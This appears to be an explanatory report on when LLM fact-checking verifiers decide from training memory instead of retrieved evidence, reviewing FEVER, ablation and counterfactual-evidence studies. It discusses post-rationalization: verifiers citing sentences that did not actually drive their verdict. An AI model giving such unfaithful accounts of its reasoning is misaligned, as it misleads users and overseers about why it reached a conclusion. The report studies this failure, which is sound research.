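# When fact-checking models decide from memory instead of the retrieved evidence

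## How a verifier can answer from memory

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether evidence supports a claim. Organisations such as PolitiFact check claims by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Many automated systems now leave the central step to a large language model, called a verifier, which reads a claim together with some evidence and returns a verdict.

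A language model learns many facts during training. It can base its verdict on those facts and still write an explanation that attributes the verdict to the retrieved evidence. A reader usually cannot tell from the output alone whether the model did this.

### From a claim to an explanation

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as an example in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A fact-checking system first has to decide that the claim is worth checking and can be checked. It would reject "Queen is the best band in Britain" at this stage, because no evidence can settle a matter of taste. The system may then look for an existing fact-check of the same claim, a step that *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists among the field's five main tasks. If it finds none, a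 search component retrieves evidence, meaning passages that seem relevant to the claim, from Wikipedia, a news archive or the open web. The verifier reads this evidence, returns a verdict, and usually adds an explanation that cites particular sentences.

Deng and colleagues write the work of the system as one function:

FC(c, S) → (l, E)

Here c is the claim, S the set of sentences available as evidence, l the verdict, and E the sentences from S that the system cites to support the verdict. The function's inputs are c and S, but a language model has a third input, its training, which the notation omits.

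The verdict l commonly takes one of three values: supported, refuted, or not enough information. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used these to label 185,445 claims against Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. Suppose the claim is that Queen formed in London. The right label is "supported" if a retrieved sentence says the band formed in London, "refuted" if it says Manchester, even though that sentence is false, and "not enough information" if the passages cover only the band's stage costumes. The verifier prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts the claim.

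Thorne and colleagues asked their human annotators to judge claims from the selected sentences, not from their own knowledge of the world. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, they advised the label "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. By the same standard, someone who knows where Queen formed must still answer "not enough information" when the passages cover only costumes.

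The standard is imprecise, because reading evidence always requires some background knowledge. Thorne and colleagues also treat "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as refuting the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, which works only if the reader knows that Hawaii is not part of Fiji. The failure this report covers begins when the model takes the verdict itself from stored facts.

### What a model carries from training

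A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the process, the weights come to encode facts from the training text. These encoded facts are called parametric knowledge, or memory for short. The weights have no separate entry for each subject that an engineer could look up, and they don't record which document a fact came from.

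Researchers measure what a model remembers by asking it questions with no text attached, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls closed-book question answering. This memory is extensive but unreliable. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading model, closed-book questions about people, places and works. It answered 50.8 percent correctly and 48.7 percent wrongly, and almost never declined to answer.

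In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches the passages that best match each input, and a language model generates its output from the input and passages together. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, to a searchable index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages. The operator can update the system by replacing the index, and can inspect the passages the model was given. Fact verification on FEVER was among the first tasks that Lewis and colleagues tried.

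However, a model given passages can still use what it learned in training. In one output that Lewis and colleagues examined, a retrieved document influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises* but not the rest, because BART could finish the title unaided. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the system correctly answered 11.8 percent of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, perhaps using clues in the passages for some and memory for others. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for question answering, but a verifier that fills gaps from memory breaks the rule that FEVER's annotators had to follow.

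Researchers obtain a model's prior verdict, the one it gives from memory alone, by asking about a claim without supplying evidence. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of how models use supplied text, pairs a prompt that asks whether a claim is true or false with one that asks the same question "based on the accompanying evidence".

Models have no prior verdict on some claims. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims from memory, and it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them. Prior verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven models for a verdict on each claim. Qwen3-32B gave the same answer every time on about 95 percent of claims, while Mistral-7B did so on about 6 percent.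 For a model like Mistral-7B, a prior verdict from a single run is weak evidence of what the model has stored.

### Override

A knowledge conflict exists when the prior verdict (m) differs from the verdict that the evidence supports (e). Override occurs when the final verdict (f) follows memory in such a conflict (m ≠ e and f = m).

Under this definition, the result can be correct or incorrect, depending on which source is wrong. The table shows the four cases for the true claim that Queen formed in London, with Manchester as the false alternative.

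| Memory | Evidence | Verdict if it follows memory | Verdict if it follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (London) | Right (London) | Supported: correct | Supported: correct |
| Wrong (Manchester) | Right (London) | Refuted: wrong, by override | Supported: correct |
| Right (London) | Wrong (Manchester) | Supported: correct, by override | Refuted: wrong |
| Wrong (Manchester) | Wrong (Manchester) | Refuted: wrong | Refuted: wrong |

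Overriding the evidence with memory harms the verdict when the memory is wrong and the evidence is right, but protects it when the memory is right and the retrieved document is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) use "prior bias" for keeping a wrong memory despite a correct document, and "context bias" for adopting a wrong document despite a correct memory.

The same model can reject correct evidence and accept false evidence. Sun and colleagues gave their models correct evidence where the prior verdict was wrong and false evidence where it was right. Among claims on which GPT-4o-mini had given the same prior verdict in every run, correct evidence fixed only about 25 percent of the wrong verdicts, while false evidence overturned about 60 percent of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3 did better on both measures, with about 41 percent of wrong verdicts fixed and about 28 percent of right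 ones overturned. A single rate for how often a model overrides the evidence would hide both problems, because it combines harmful rejections of correct evidence with protective rejections of false evidence.

Memory and evidence can also both be wrong, in different ways. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but the model answered 20 mg from memory. It still answered 20 mg when given a document altered to read 300 mg, so it overrode the evidence with an answer that was also wrong, but by less. Sun and colleagues exclude cases in which both sources are wrong, reasoning that neither can lead to a correct verdict.

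The table omits evidence that takes no side, which is common. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected real claims from fact-checking sites and automatically retrieved web passages for them. Half of the passages had no clear stance or were insufficient to settle the claim. For such passages e is "not enough information", so a verifier that returns "supported" from memory has overridden its evidence even when the claim is true. Memory also often conflicted with evidence that did take a side. Llama 3.1 8B's memory conflicted with 58 percent of the supporting evidence. The paper describes conflicts as less prevalent in real data than in artificial test sets, where the figure reached 97 percent.

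### When both sources agree

If the model's memory and the retrieved sentence both place Queen in London, the verifier returns "supported" with the same citation whether it relied on memory or on the sentence. Deng and colleagues conclude that a high accuracy score cannot show whether a verifier depends on its evidence or recalls what it memorised.

The stricter score in common use does not help much. It gives credit only if the system gets the label right and identifies at least one of the sentences that the dataset marks as evidence. A model that remembers the answer can meet the second condition by finding a sentence that matches that answer.

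Lewis and colleagues' results on FEVER suggest how much of a verifier's score can come from sources other than retrieved evidence. BART labelled 64.0 percent of claims correctly without retrieved passages, compared with 72.5 percent for the full system with retrieval. Guessing among three equally frequent labels would give about 33 percent. BART's score may partly reflect stored facts and partly reflect wording patterns in the claims, which the model could learn from FEVER's training examples. To learn what decided a verdict when memory and the evidence agree, researchers have to remove the evidence or replace it with counterfactual evidence, which they alter or write to support the opposite verdict.

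### Disbelieving, misreading and ignoring

Suppose someone edits the retrieved passage to say that Queen formed in Manchester, and the verifier still returns "supported". Three different processes could have produced that label.

The model may register what the passage says but reject it as false. Sometimes it states this rejection in its answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts in retrieved passages with false variants and put the original questions again to six small open models. In 140 answers, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value, gave the value from its training, and objected that the source appeared to be wrong. The other five models did this six times in total. A verifier that must return one label can include such an objection only in its explanation.

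A model's disbelief can also go unstated, in which case it has to be inferred from the model's answers. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o adopted the altered document's figure when it was 45 mg but kept its own answer of 20 mg when the figure was 300 mg. Across their questions, Wu and colleagues found that the further a document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. If the model had never used the document, the size of the error would have made no difference.

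Misreading occurs when the model fails to understand the evidence. It might, for example, take a sentence about Queen's formation in Manchester for one about an early concert there. Real evidence gives models many chances to misread. In FEVER, 16.82 percent of claims require the reader to combine several sentences. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, the reader needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. Length may also matter. Hagström and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B followed long refuting passages less faithfully than short ones, though no single property of a passage predicted much on their real-world data. A model that misreads a passage can still reach the verdict it would have given from memory, and the result then looks the same as override.

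The passage may also have had no influence at all. Hagström and colleagues come close to measuring this by comparing the probability a model assigns to each verdict with and without the evidence. If the probabilities barely move, the evidence made little difference. If they move away from the verdict the evidence supports, the passage must have had an effect, which points to disbelief or misreading. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, they saw this movement away from the supported verdict often with artificial refuting evidence and rarely with real evidence.

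The distinction matters because an instruction to trust the evidence over memory might change the verdict of a model that disbelieves a passage, but would not help one that misreads it. Most experiments record only the label, so they cannot separate the three cases. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their test, in which they delete the sentences a verifier cites and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, the verifier may have relied little on those sentences, or it may have cited the wrong ones.

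### The verdict and the explanation need separate tests

In the full failure, a verifier takes its verdict from memory and then wrongly credits the evidence. Either error can occur alone. A verifier might answer "supported" and explain that the passages do not mention where Queen formed, but that the band is known to come from London. It has overridden its evidence but explained its verdict accurately. Another verifier might follow a passage correctly but cite the wrong sentence from it.

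To test the first part, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Sun and colleagues do this, but their study excludes free-form explanations. To test the second part, researchers have to compare what the explanation credits with what actually influenced the verdict. Guo and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its result. Abbas and colleagues apply the same idea to citations. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. A correct but unfaithful citation is a case of post-rationalization, in which the model reaches its answer first and then cites a passage that appears to support it. Checking that the cited sentence places Queen in London would not detect post-rationalization.

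## Verdicts that stand without the evidence

The simplest way to test whether a verifier needs its evidence is to compare its accuracy with and without that evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five open models on three sets of claims. HOVER's claims require the reader to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, FEVEROUS includes evidence from tables, and ClimateFEVER covers climate change. The models had to answer either "supports" or "refutes".

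Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy from the claim alone, then accuracy with gold evidence. Gold evidence means the sentences labeled in the dataset as correct and sufficient for the true verdict.

| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.81 | 0.79, 0.83 |
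| Qwen3-32B | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.84 |

Every model did better with the evidence, but the gain depended heavily on the dataset. On FEVEROUS it reached 0.20 for three of the five models. Qwen3-32B gained only 0.03 on ClimateFEVER and 0.01 on HOVER.

### Why a small gain proves little

Qwen3-32B may have used HOVER's evidence even though its accuracy rose by only 0.01, because the change in accuracy reflects only the number of verdicts corrected minus the number made wrong. Suppose a model judges 64 of 100 claims correctly from memory. If it ignores the evidence, it will still get 64 right. If the evidence leads it to correct 16 wrong verdicts and change 15 right ones to wrong, it will get 65 right, even though 31 verdicts have changed.

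A model could easily get HOVER verdicts wrong by failing to connect facts from different articles. HOVER also has a single label for claims that the evidence refutes and claims that it leaves open. The study treats that label as "refutes", so a model that found the evidence inconclusive had no accurate answer to give.

On ClimateFEVER the models had less room to improve because they already labeled most claims correctly. That accuracy overstates their knowledge of the climate. The study's precision and recall figures imply that one of the two labels covers about 72 percent of the claims, so a program that always gave that label would match Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.72. Llama did distinguish between the labels to some extent, since its macro-F1, which weights both labels equally, was 0.71, compared with about 0.42 for such a program.

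A large gain is easier to interpret. When Llama 3.1 70B rises from 0.62 to 0.82 on FEVEROUS, the evidence must have changed at least a fifth of its verdicts. Another experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues also suggests that this model doesn't simply answer from memory. They placed the gold evidence inside a long, irrelevant text, the Wikipedia article about llamas. The model's accuracy on ClimateFEVER was 0.83 from the claim alone, but it fell to 0.54 when the evidence appeared a fifth of the way into a prompt of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). If the model had answered from memory, adding the article would not have changed its accuracy.

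### Right answers from the wording of a claim

A model can reach a correct verdict without evidence and without relying on stored facts. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER's claims without showing it the evidence. It labeled 61.7 percent of them correctly, compared with about 33 percent for guessing, and scored about 8 percentage points below a leading system that read the evidence.

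They traced much of this success to how people had written the false claims. FEVER's annotators produced many of them by altering true statements, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" came from refuted claims. "Failed to" and "incapable" were similarly strong signs of a refuted claim. A model that learns these associations can refute a claim about a person it has never encountered.

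To estimate how much stored facts contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice. The first version started with numerical representations of words learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and the second started with random numbers. They scored 57.3 and 54.1 percent respectively, and the researchers concluded that world knowledge was probably not the main reason for the high scores. However, they chose the simpler classifier because BERT had learned from Wikipedia, so we can't tell from this comparison how much BERT itself drew on stored facts.

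To fix this, they built a test in which the claim alone doesn't reveal the verdict. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a new pair about a contrary fact, then matched each claim with both pieces of evidence. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" appears once with evidence that he is English and once with evidence that he is American, and so does "Tim Roth is an American actor". A BERT model that read the evidence scored 86.2 percent on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims but 58.3 percent on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Wording cues can explain this drop, but so can memory, because some of the new evidence is false and a model that relied on remembered facts would get those pairs wrong.

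These cues are strong when a test leaves out claims labelled "not enough information". *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 79.1 percent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims without evidence and 92.2 percent with it. When the test included all three labels, RoBERTa scored 61.5 percent without evidence and 88.9 percent with it.

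A prompted verifier may not have been trained on FEVER's labels, so it may rely less on such cues. But these datasets are older than the models now tested on them. As Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have seen the data during training, in which case it could recall a claim's label as well as the facts behind it.

### Memory can shape the evidence before the verifier reads it

A model that must choose between two labels has to guess when it has no information about a claim. Bakke and Heggelund let Llama 3.1 8B abstain when they tested it from memory alone on 500 real-world claims. It gave verdicts on 265, labeling 133 as refuted, 99 as supported, and 33 as having conflicting evidence. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of an adapted version of HerO, a fact-checking system that runs on the same model but retrieves documents.

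The two sets of verdicts matched on only 31.2 percent of the claims, largely because HerO hardly ever abstained. Agreement was highest for refuted claims, at 81.2 percent. But HerO refuted 66.8 percent of all claims, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Bakke and Heggelund did not score the memory-only verdicts against the true labels, so their experiment shows how often Llama gives a verdict without evidence but not how often that verdict is right.

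In HerO, the model's memory also affects which documents the system finds. Before searching, the system has Llama write hypothetical fact-checking articles about the claim, then looks for documents that resemble them. Bakke and Heggelund varied the instructions for this step. Llama cited a biography of Steve Jobs when asked to support the claim that Sean Connery refused in a letter to Jobs to appear in an Apple commercial, but called the story a popular myth when asked to refute it.

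The instructions changed the search results considerably. Of all the documents that the supporting and refuting versions retrieved, only 42 percent appeared in both lists. Llama also refused to produce at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to produce a refuting passage for only two.

Yet the distribution of verdicts barely changed. Supporting passages lowered the share of refuted claims by 4 points, and the other versions changed it by less than one point. The decisive documents may have appeared in every list, different documents may have contained much the same information, or the verdicts may have depended little on the documents. The last explanation seems less likely, because the model abstained on 47 percent of the claims in the experiment on memory alone but on 2.4 percent when it had documents.

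The finding still shows that tests that only change what the verifier reads can miss some of the influence of the model's memory. If that memory helped select the evidence, a verdict can follow the evidence closely and still reflect the memory.

### Removing part of the evidence

Withholding all the evidence changes the task, because a model with nothing to read may treat the claim as a general-knowledge question. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed only part of the evidence. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three datasets, including FEVER and HOVER, and selected claims that all three models had judged correctly. They then deleted a sentence or phrase from the gold evidence for each claim and recorded whether the models still treated the evidence as sufficient. Human annotators, told to ignore anything else they knew, decided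 whether the shortened evidence still settled the claim.

The researchers sampled 1,000 cases in which all three models kept their verdicts after some of the evidence was removed. In 430 of them, annotators found that the remaining evidence no longer settled the claim. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on facts from training, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The models had particular trouble with missing adverbial phrases, detecting 21 percent of them, compared with 63 percent of missing dates.

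In the other 570 cases, the models were right to keep their verdicts. Usually the deleted words had not mattered, and sometimes the remaining text repeated them. Deleting whole sentences from FEVER also left enough evidence to settle the claim in 166 of 600 sampled cases. The researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases in which the models agreed to keep their verdicts, agreed to change them, or disagreed, so these figures are not natural rates. But they show that a model can be right to keep its verdict after a deletion, and that anyone who removes evidence has to check what remains.

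### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng and colleagues applied the idea to more recent language models and let each verifier's own citations determine what to remove. They call the procedure Fact-Ablated Evaluation, or FAE. The verifier reads a claim with a set of numbered sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it cites. The researchers delete those sentences and ask for a new verdict on the same claim. They then delete whatever the verifier cites this time, and continue until they have made four rounds of deletions:

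Sʳ⁺¹ = Sʳ \ Eʳ

Here Sʳ is the set of sentences available after r rounds, Eʳ is the subset the verifier cites, and the backslash means "without".

The test uses only claims whose correct label is "supported" or "refuted". After the researchers delete the sentences that settle a claim, a verifier that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". In one example, Llama 3 8B labelled a claim about Queen "supported" and cited sentence 1. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model gave the same verdict and cited sentence 7.

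FAE's scores rest on accuracy after each round, aᵣ, which is the share of claims that still receive their original correct label. Before any deletion this is a₀, and high accuracy is good. After the deletions, a verifier that depends on its evidence should have an accuracy close to zero. Deng and colleagues first express what is left as a fraction of the starting accuracy:

gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀

Immediate Sensitivity (IS) is the proportion of accuracy lost after one round, and End-State Retention (ER) is the proportion lost by the final round, R. The name "End-State Retention" is confusing, since a high ER means the model has retained little of its accuracy.

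IS = 1 − g₁

ER = 1 − g_R

Ideal Offset (IO) covers all the rounds, and uses accuracy itself instead of the fraction:

IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R

GPT-4o-mini, for example, started with 87.24 percent accuracy on FEVER. Its IS of 54.91 percent means it kept 45.09 percent of that accuracy after the first deletion, so it still labelled about 39 percent of all the claims correctly (0.4509 × 87.24 = 39.3). Its ER of 78.21 means accuracy fell to 19.0 percent after four rounds, and its IO of 71.27 means accuracy averaged 28.7 percent across them.

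The next table gives the FEVER results, in percent, for all four off-the-shelf models in the main comparison. Accuracy after deletion is calculated from IS and ER as before.

| Model | Accuracy at start | After one round | After four rounds | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
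| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |

Verdicts were less persistent on three other datasets, which cover scientific claims (SciFact), climate change and COVID-19. By the fourth round, every model had lost more than 92 percent of its starting accuracy on each dataset, except Llama 3.1 8B, which kept 27 percent on the climate claims.

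The models rarely switched between "supported" and "refuted" as evidence was deleted. The highest rate was 2.98 percent, for Llama on SciFact. Random guessing between the two labels would have produced many more switches, so the verdicts that stayed the same had some stable basis.

### Signals inside the model

Deng and colleagues looked for signs that this stable source was parametric knowledge. They ran a model on prompts that included evidence and on prompts that told it to use only its own knowledge. For each kind of prompt, they ranked the model's neurons (its small internal computing units) by how strongly they responded, and kept the top neurons that together accounted for 90 percent of the total signal. The two groups of neurons overlapped by 73.3 percent.

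They attribute the neurons specific to the second prompt to knowledge from training. But the prompts also differed in length and instructions, and either difference could activate different neurons. The overlap also doesn't show which neurons determined the verdict.

They also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took the state at the end of the prompt, immediately before the model produced its answer, and calculated:

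Dir = cos(hʳ − h⁰, hᴷ − h⁰)

The state with all the evidence is h⁰, the state after r rounds of deletion is hʳ, and the state when the model receives only the claim and must use general knowledge is hᴷ. The cosine measures how closely the change from h⁰ to hʳ matches the direction of the change from h⁰ to hᴷ. A value of 1 means that deleting evidence moves the state in exactly the direction of the memory-only state, and 0 means that the two changes are unrelated.

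On SciFact, the average for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.427 to 0.456 as the deletions continued. The average stayed near 0.430 for a version that Deng and colleagues had trained to abstain when evidence was missing. The two models differed more clearly on FEVER and the COVID-19 claims, but their confidence intervals overlapped on the climate claims.

Deng and colleagues interpret the rise as a return to parametric knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the text got shorter. The memory-only prompt contains no documents, so each deletion makes the other prompt more like it, and this alone could move the hidden state in the same direction. The trained model's average stayed flatter even though its texts shrank too, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. However, that model had also learned to give a different label, and a hidden state measured just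 before the answer may partly reflect which label is coming.

### How much of the persistence is memory?

Deng and colleagues conclude from these results that current off-the-shelf verifiers rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, which is a stronger claim than their scores support. Only Llama 3.1 8B kept more than half of its accuracy after one round of deletions, so even if every verdict that was still correct came from memory, memory would account for at most half of the other models' accuracy. By the fourth round on FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept about 22 percent of its starting accuracy and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite less than 2 percent.

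We also can't assume that every surviving verdict came from memory. On FEVER, the four models initially cited only 65 to 70 percent of the gold sentences, so roughly a third of the gold sentences remained when the researchers deleted the cited ones and asked again. For about 5 percent of the claims, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict without citing any gold sentence, so the first deletion removed none of the gold evidence for those claims. FEVER's annotators also did not mark every sentence that could settle a claim. A verifier that keeps its verdict because it finds another good sentence is working correctly, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to distinguish this from recall.

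The pattern across rounds fits this explanation, at least for some models. Deleting sentences from the evidence doesn't change what a model remembers, so if memory alone had sustained the verdicts that survived the first round, accuracy should have stayed roughly level afterwards. Gemini's accuracy fell from 20.1 to 1.3 percent, as expected if each round removed more of the remaining evidence. The decline is not conclusive, because a model might also abstain more readily as the text gets shorter, even though it remembers as much as before.

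*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how a model responds when people have confirmed that the evidence is insufficient. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, without special training, on 54 SciFact examples in which the passage was related to the claim but did not settle it. The model answered "not enough information" on 96.3 percent of them. In FAE, the same model kept about 37 percent of its starting accuracy on SciFact after one round of deletions and about 3 percent after four.

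From Qiu and colleagues' result, we would expect far fewer verdicts to have survived if the first deletion had removed all the decisive evidence. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different claims and prompts. Qwen also overused the abstaining label in Qiu and colleagues' wider test, giving it to 45.3 percent of examples when it was the correct label for 34.5 percent.

Their work also shows how hard it is to produce insufficient evidence. They selected 250 passages that were supposed to leave a claim open, but human annotators rejected 10.8 percent of them because they settled the claim, were ambiguous, or were invalid.

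A model can also give verdicts without sufficient evidence because its training examples taught it the wrong cue for abstaining. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data in which a placeholder saying there was no evidence stood in for every case of insufficient evidence. The model then correctly abstained on 1.1 percent of the 54 examples, down from 96.3 percent. It had learned to respond to the placeholder, so it gave definite verdicts on related but inconclusive passages. Someone who saw only those verdicts might think the model was answering from memory, although fine-tuning had changed how it responded to incomplete text.

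The case for memory is strongest for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. After four rounds of deletions, they still labelled 26.7 and 19.0 percent of the claims correctly. Deng and colleagues stopped there because accuracy had levelled off, and they report that beyond this point verifiers often cited sentence numbers that did not exist. Such a verdict clearly does not rest on the sentence it cites. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, so the models could plausibly have used stored knowledge, but they could also have used cues in the claims' wording. RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent without evidence on the same kind of claims that FAE uses, those labelled supported or refuted.

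None of the three FAE scores uses the verdict the model would give without evidence. A more direct test would first have the model judge each claim from memory, then check whether the verdicts that stay the same after evidence is deleted are mostly ones it already gave from memory. Any evidence left after deletion should help with both familiar and unfamiliar claims, while parametric knowledge can help only with familiar ones. People would also need to check the remaining sentences, as they did for Atanasova and colleagues.

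### When a verifier abstains

A switch to "not enough information" is no easier to interpret, because some verifiers give that answer even when they have received complete evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on an open model with 9 billion parameters. In their easiest setting, the system wrongly returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

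In 15 of those 33 cases, the model abstained. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict that automatic checks then overturned. One claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions. In its reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage to match and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

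Pavlíček and colleagues also found that identical requests sometimes produced different verdicts. Some of the changes that follow a deletion may therefore not be caused by it. Repeating the question with the evidence unchanged would show how many, but FAE's scores don't include that comparison.

A verifier can also get a high IS score while relying on memory. For example, it might check only whether the text contains a sentence about where Queen formed, and then answer from memory. It returns "supported" when the sentence is present and abstains when researchers delete it, which FAE counts as evidence dependence. But it would still return "supported" if the sentence named Manchester, and researchers can discover this only by changing the content of the evidence.

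## What happens when the evidence is replaced with false evidence

Counterfactual evidence tests whether a verifier uses the content of the evidence, while deleting a sentence tests whether that sentence's presence matters. A verifier that follows the altered passage will change its verdict from "supported" to "refuted".

The results are also easier to score than those of a deletion test, because the right response is a definite verdict rather than an abstention. But the test works only if the rewritten passage supports that verdict, and the results depend on how believable the passage is.

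### Three ways to falsify a passage

The table shows three common methods, applied to one piece of evidence for the claim that Queen formed in London. The sentences are illustrations.

| Method | Evidence the verifier receives |
|---|---|
| None (original) | Queen formed in London, where Brian May was studying at Imperial College. |
| Entity substitution | Queen formed in Manchester, where Brian May was studying at Imperial College. |
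| Negation | Queen did not form in London, where Brian May was studying at Imperial College. |
| Passage written by a model | Queen formed in Manchester, where its members met as students. The band built a following in the city's clubs and moved to London only after signing a recording contract. |

Entity substitution replaces a name, place, date or number with another. A program can do this to thousands of passages with almost no effort, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes it as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. The same survey notes that the substitution can make a passage ungrammatical. It can also make a passage less coherent, as in the example above, where a model that knows Imperial College is in London has a reason to doubt Manchester.

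Negated evidence contradicts the claim without offering an alternative. It rules out London as the place where the band formed but doesn't name another. The contradiction also depends on the single word "not", and a model that misses it will return its old verdict without having used memory to override the evidence.

A passage written by a model can leave out details that conflict with the false fact and give that fact a plausible background. But the passage's length, wording and amount of detail change along with the fact, so it's harder to tell which change affected the verifier's verdict.

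Researchers can also vary how false the evidence is. For questions about names, Wu and colleagues had a model alter the name slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". One of their cases shows that a model can reject a false passage without returning to its earlier answer. Asked from memory where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o wrongly answered Kharkiv. It answered Sevastopol when a document said so. When the document said "Simpsonsopolis", it gave the correct city, Simferopol. The garbled name may have helped it recall the real one.

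### Why early models seemed so stubborn

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution to measure how often models answer from memory. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, replaced every mention of the answer with another entity, and asked again. In one example, the altered passage said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

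They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. A ratio of zero means the model never kept the original answer.

The main tests used T5, a language model that Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. Its ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its fine-tuning data, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers appeared in that data, and only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers did not. The answers T5 gave from memory therefore seem to have come mostly from fine-tuning and not from its broader knowledge of the world.

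The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, and these were common. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of them from cases where they had replaced the passage's answer with another of the same type, and found that the model had made up 19. For example, a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". A verifier that must choose between two labels will still return one of them when a strange passage confuses it, and that verdict may happen to match the prior verdict.

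Human graders judged 84 percent of the same-type substitutions grammatical, compared with 98 percent of the original passages. Longpre and colleagues also made deliberately nonsensical substitutions, such as putting a name where a number belonged. With these substitutions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its fine-tuning data, which is reasonable when the substituted answer makes no sense.

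A model may also keep its answer because other evidence still supports it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested this by altering different proportions of the retrieved passages. On questions whose answers did not overlap with the training data, the model gave the original answer 67 percent of the time when a quarter of the passages were false. When all were false, it never gave the original answer and gave the substitute 68 percent of the time. If someone alters only one passage, a model that keeps its verdict may be relying on the unaltered ones.

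### Small edits that reverse a verdict

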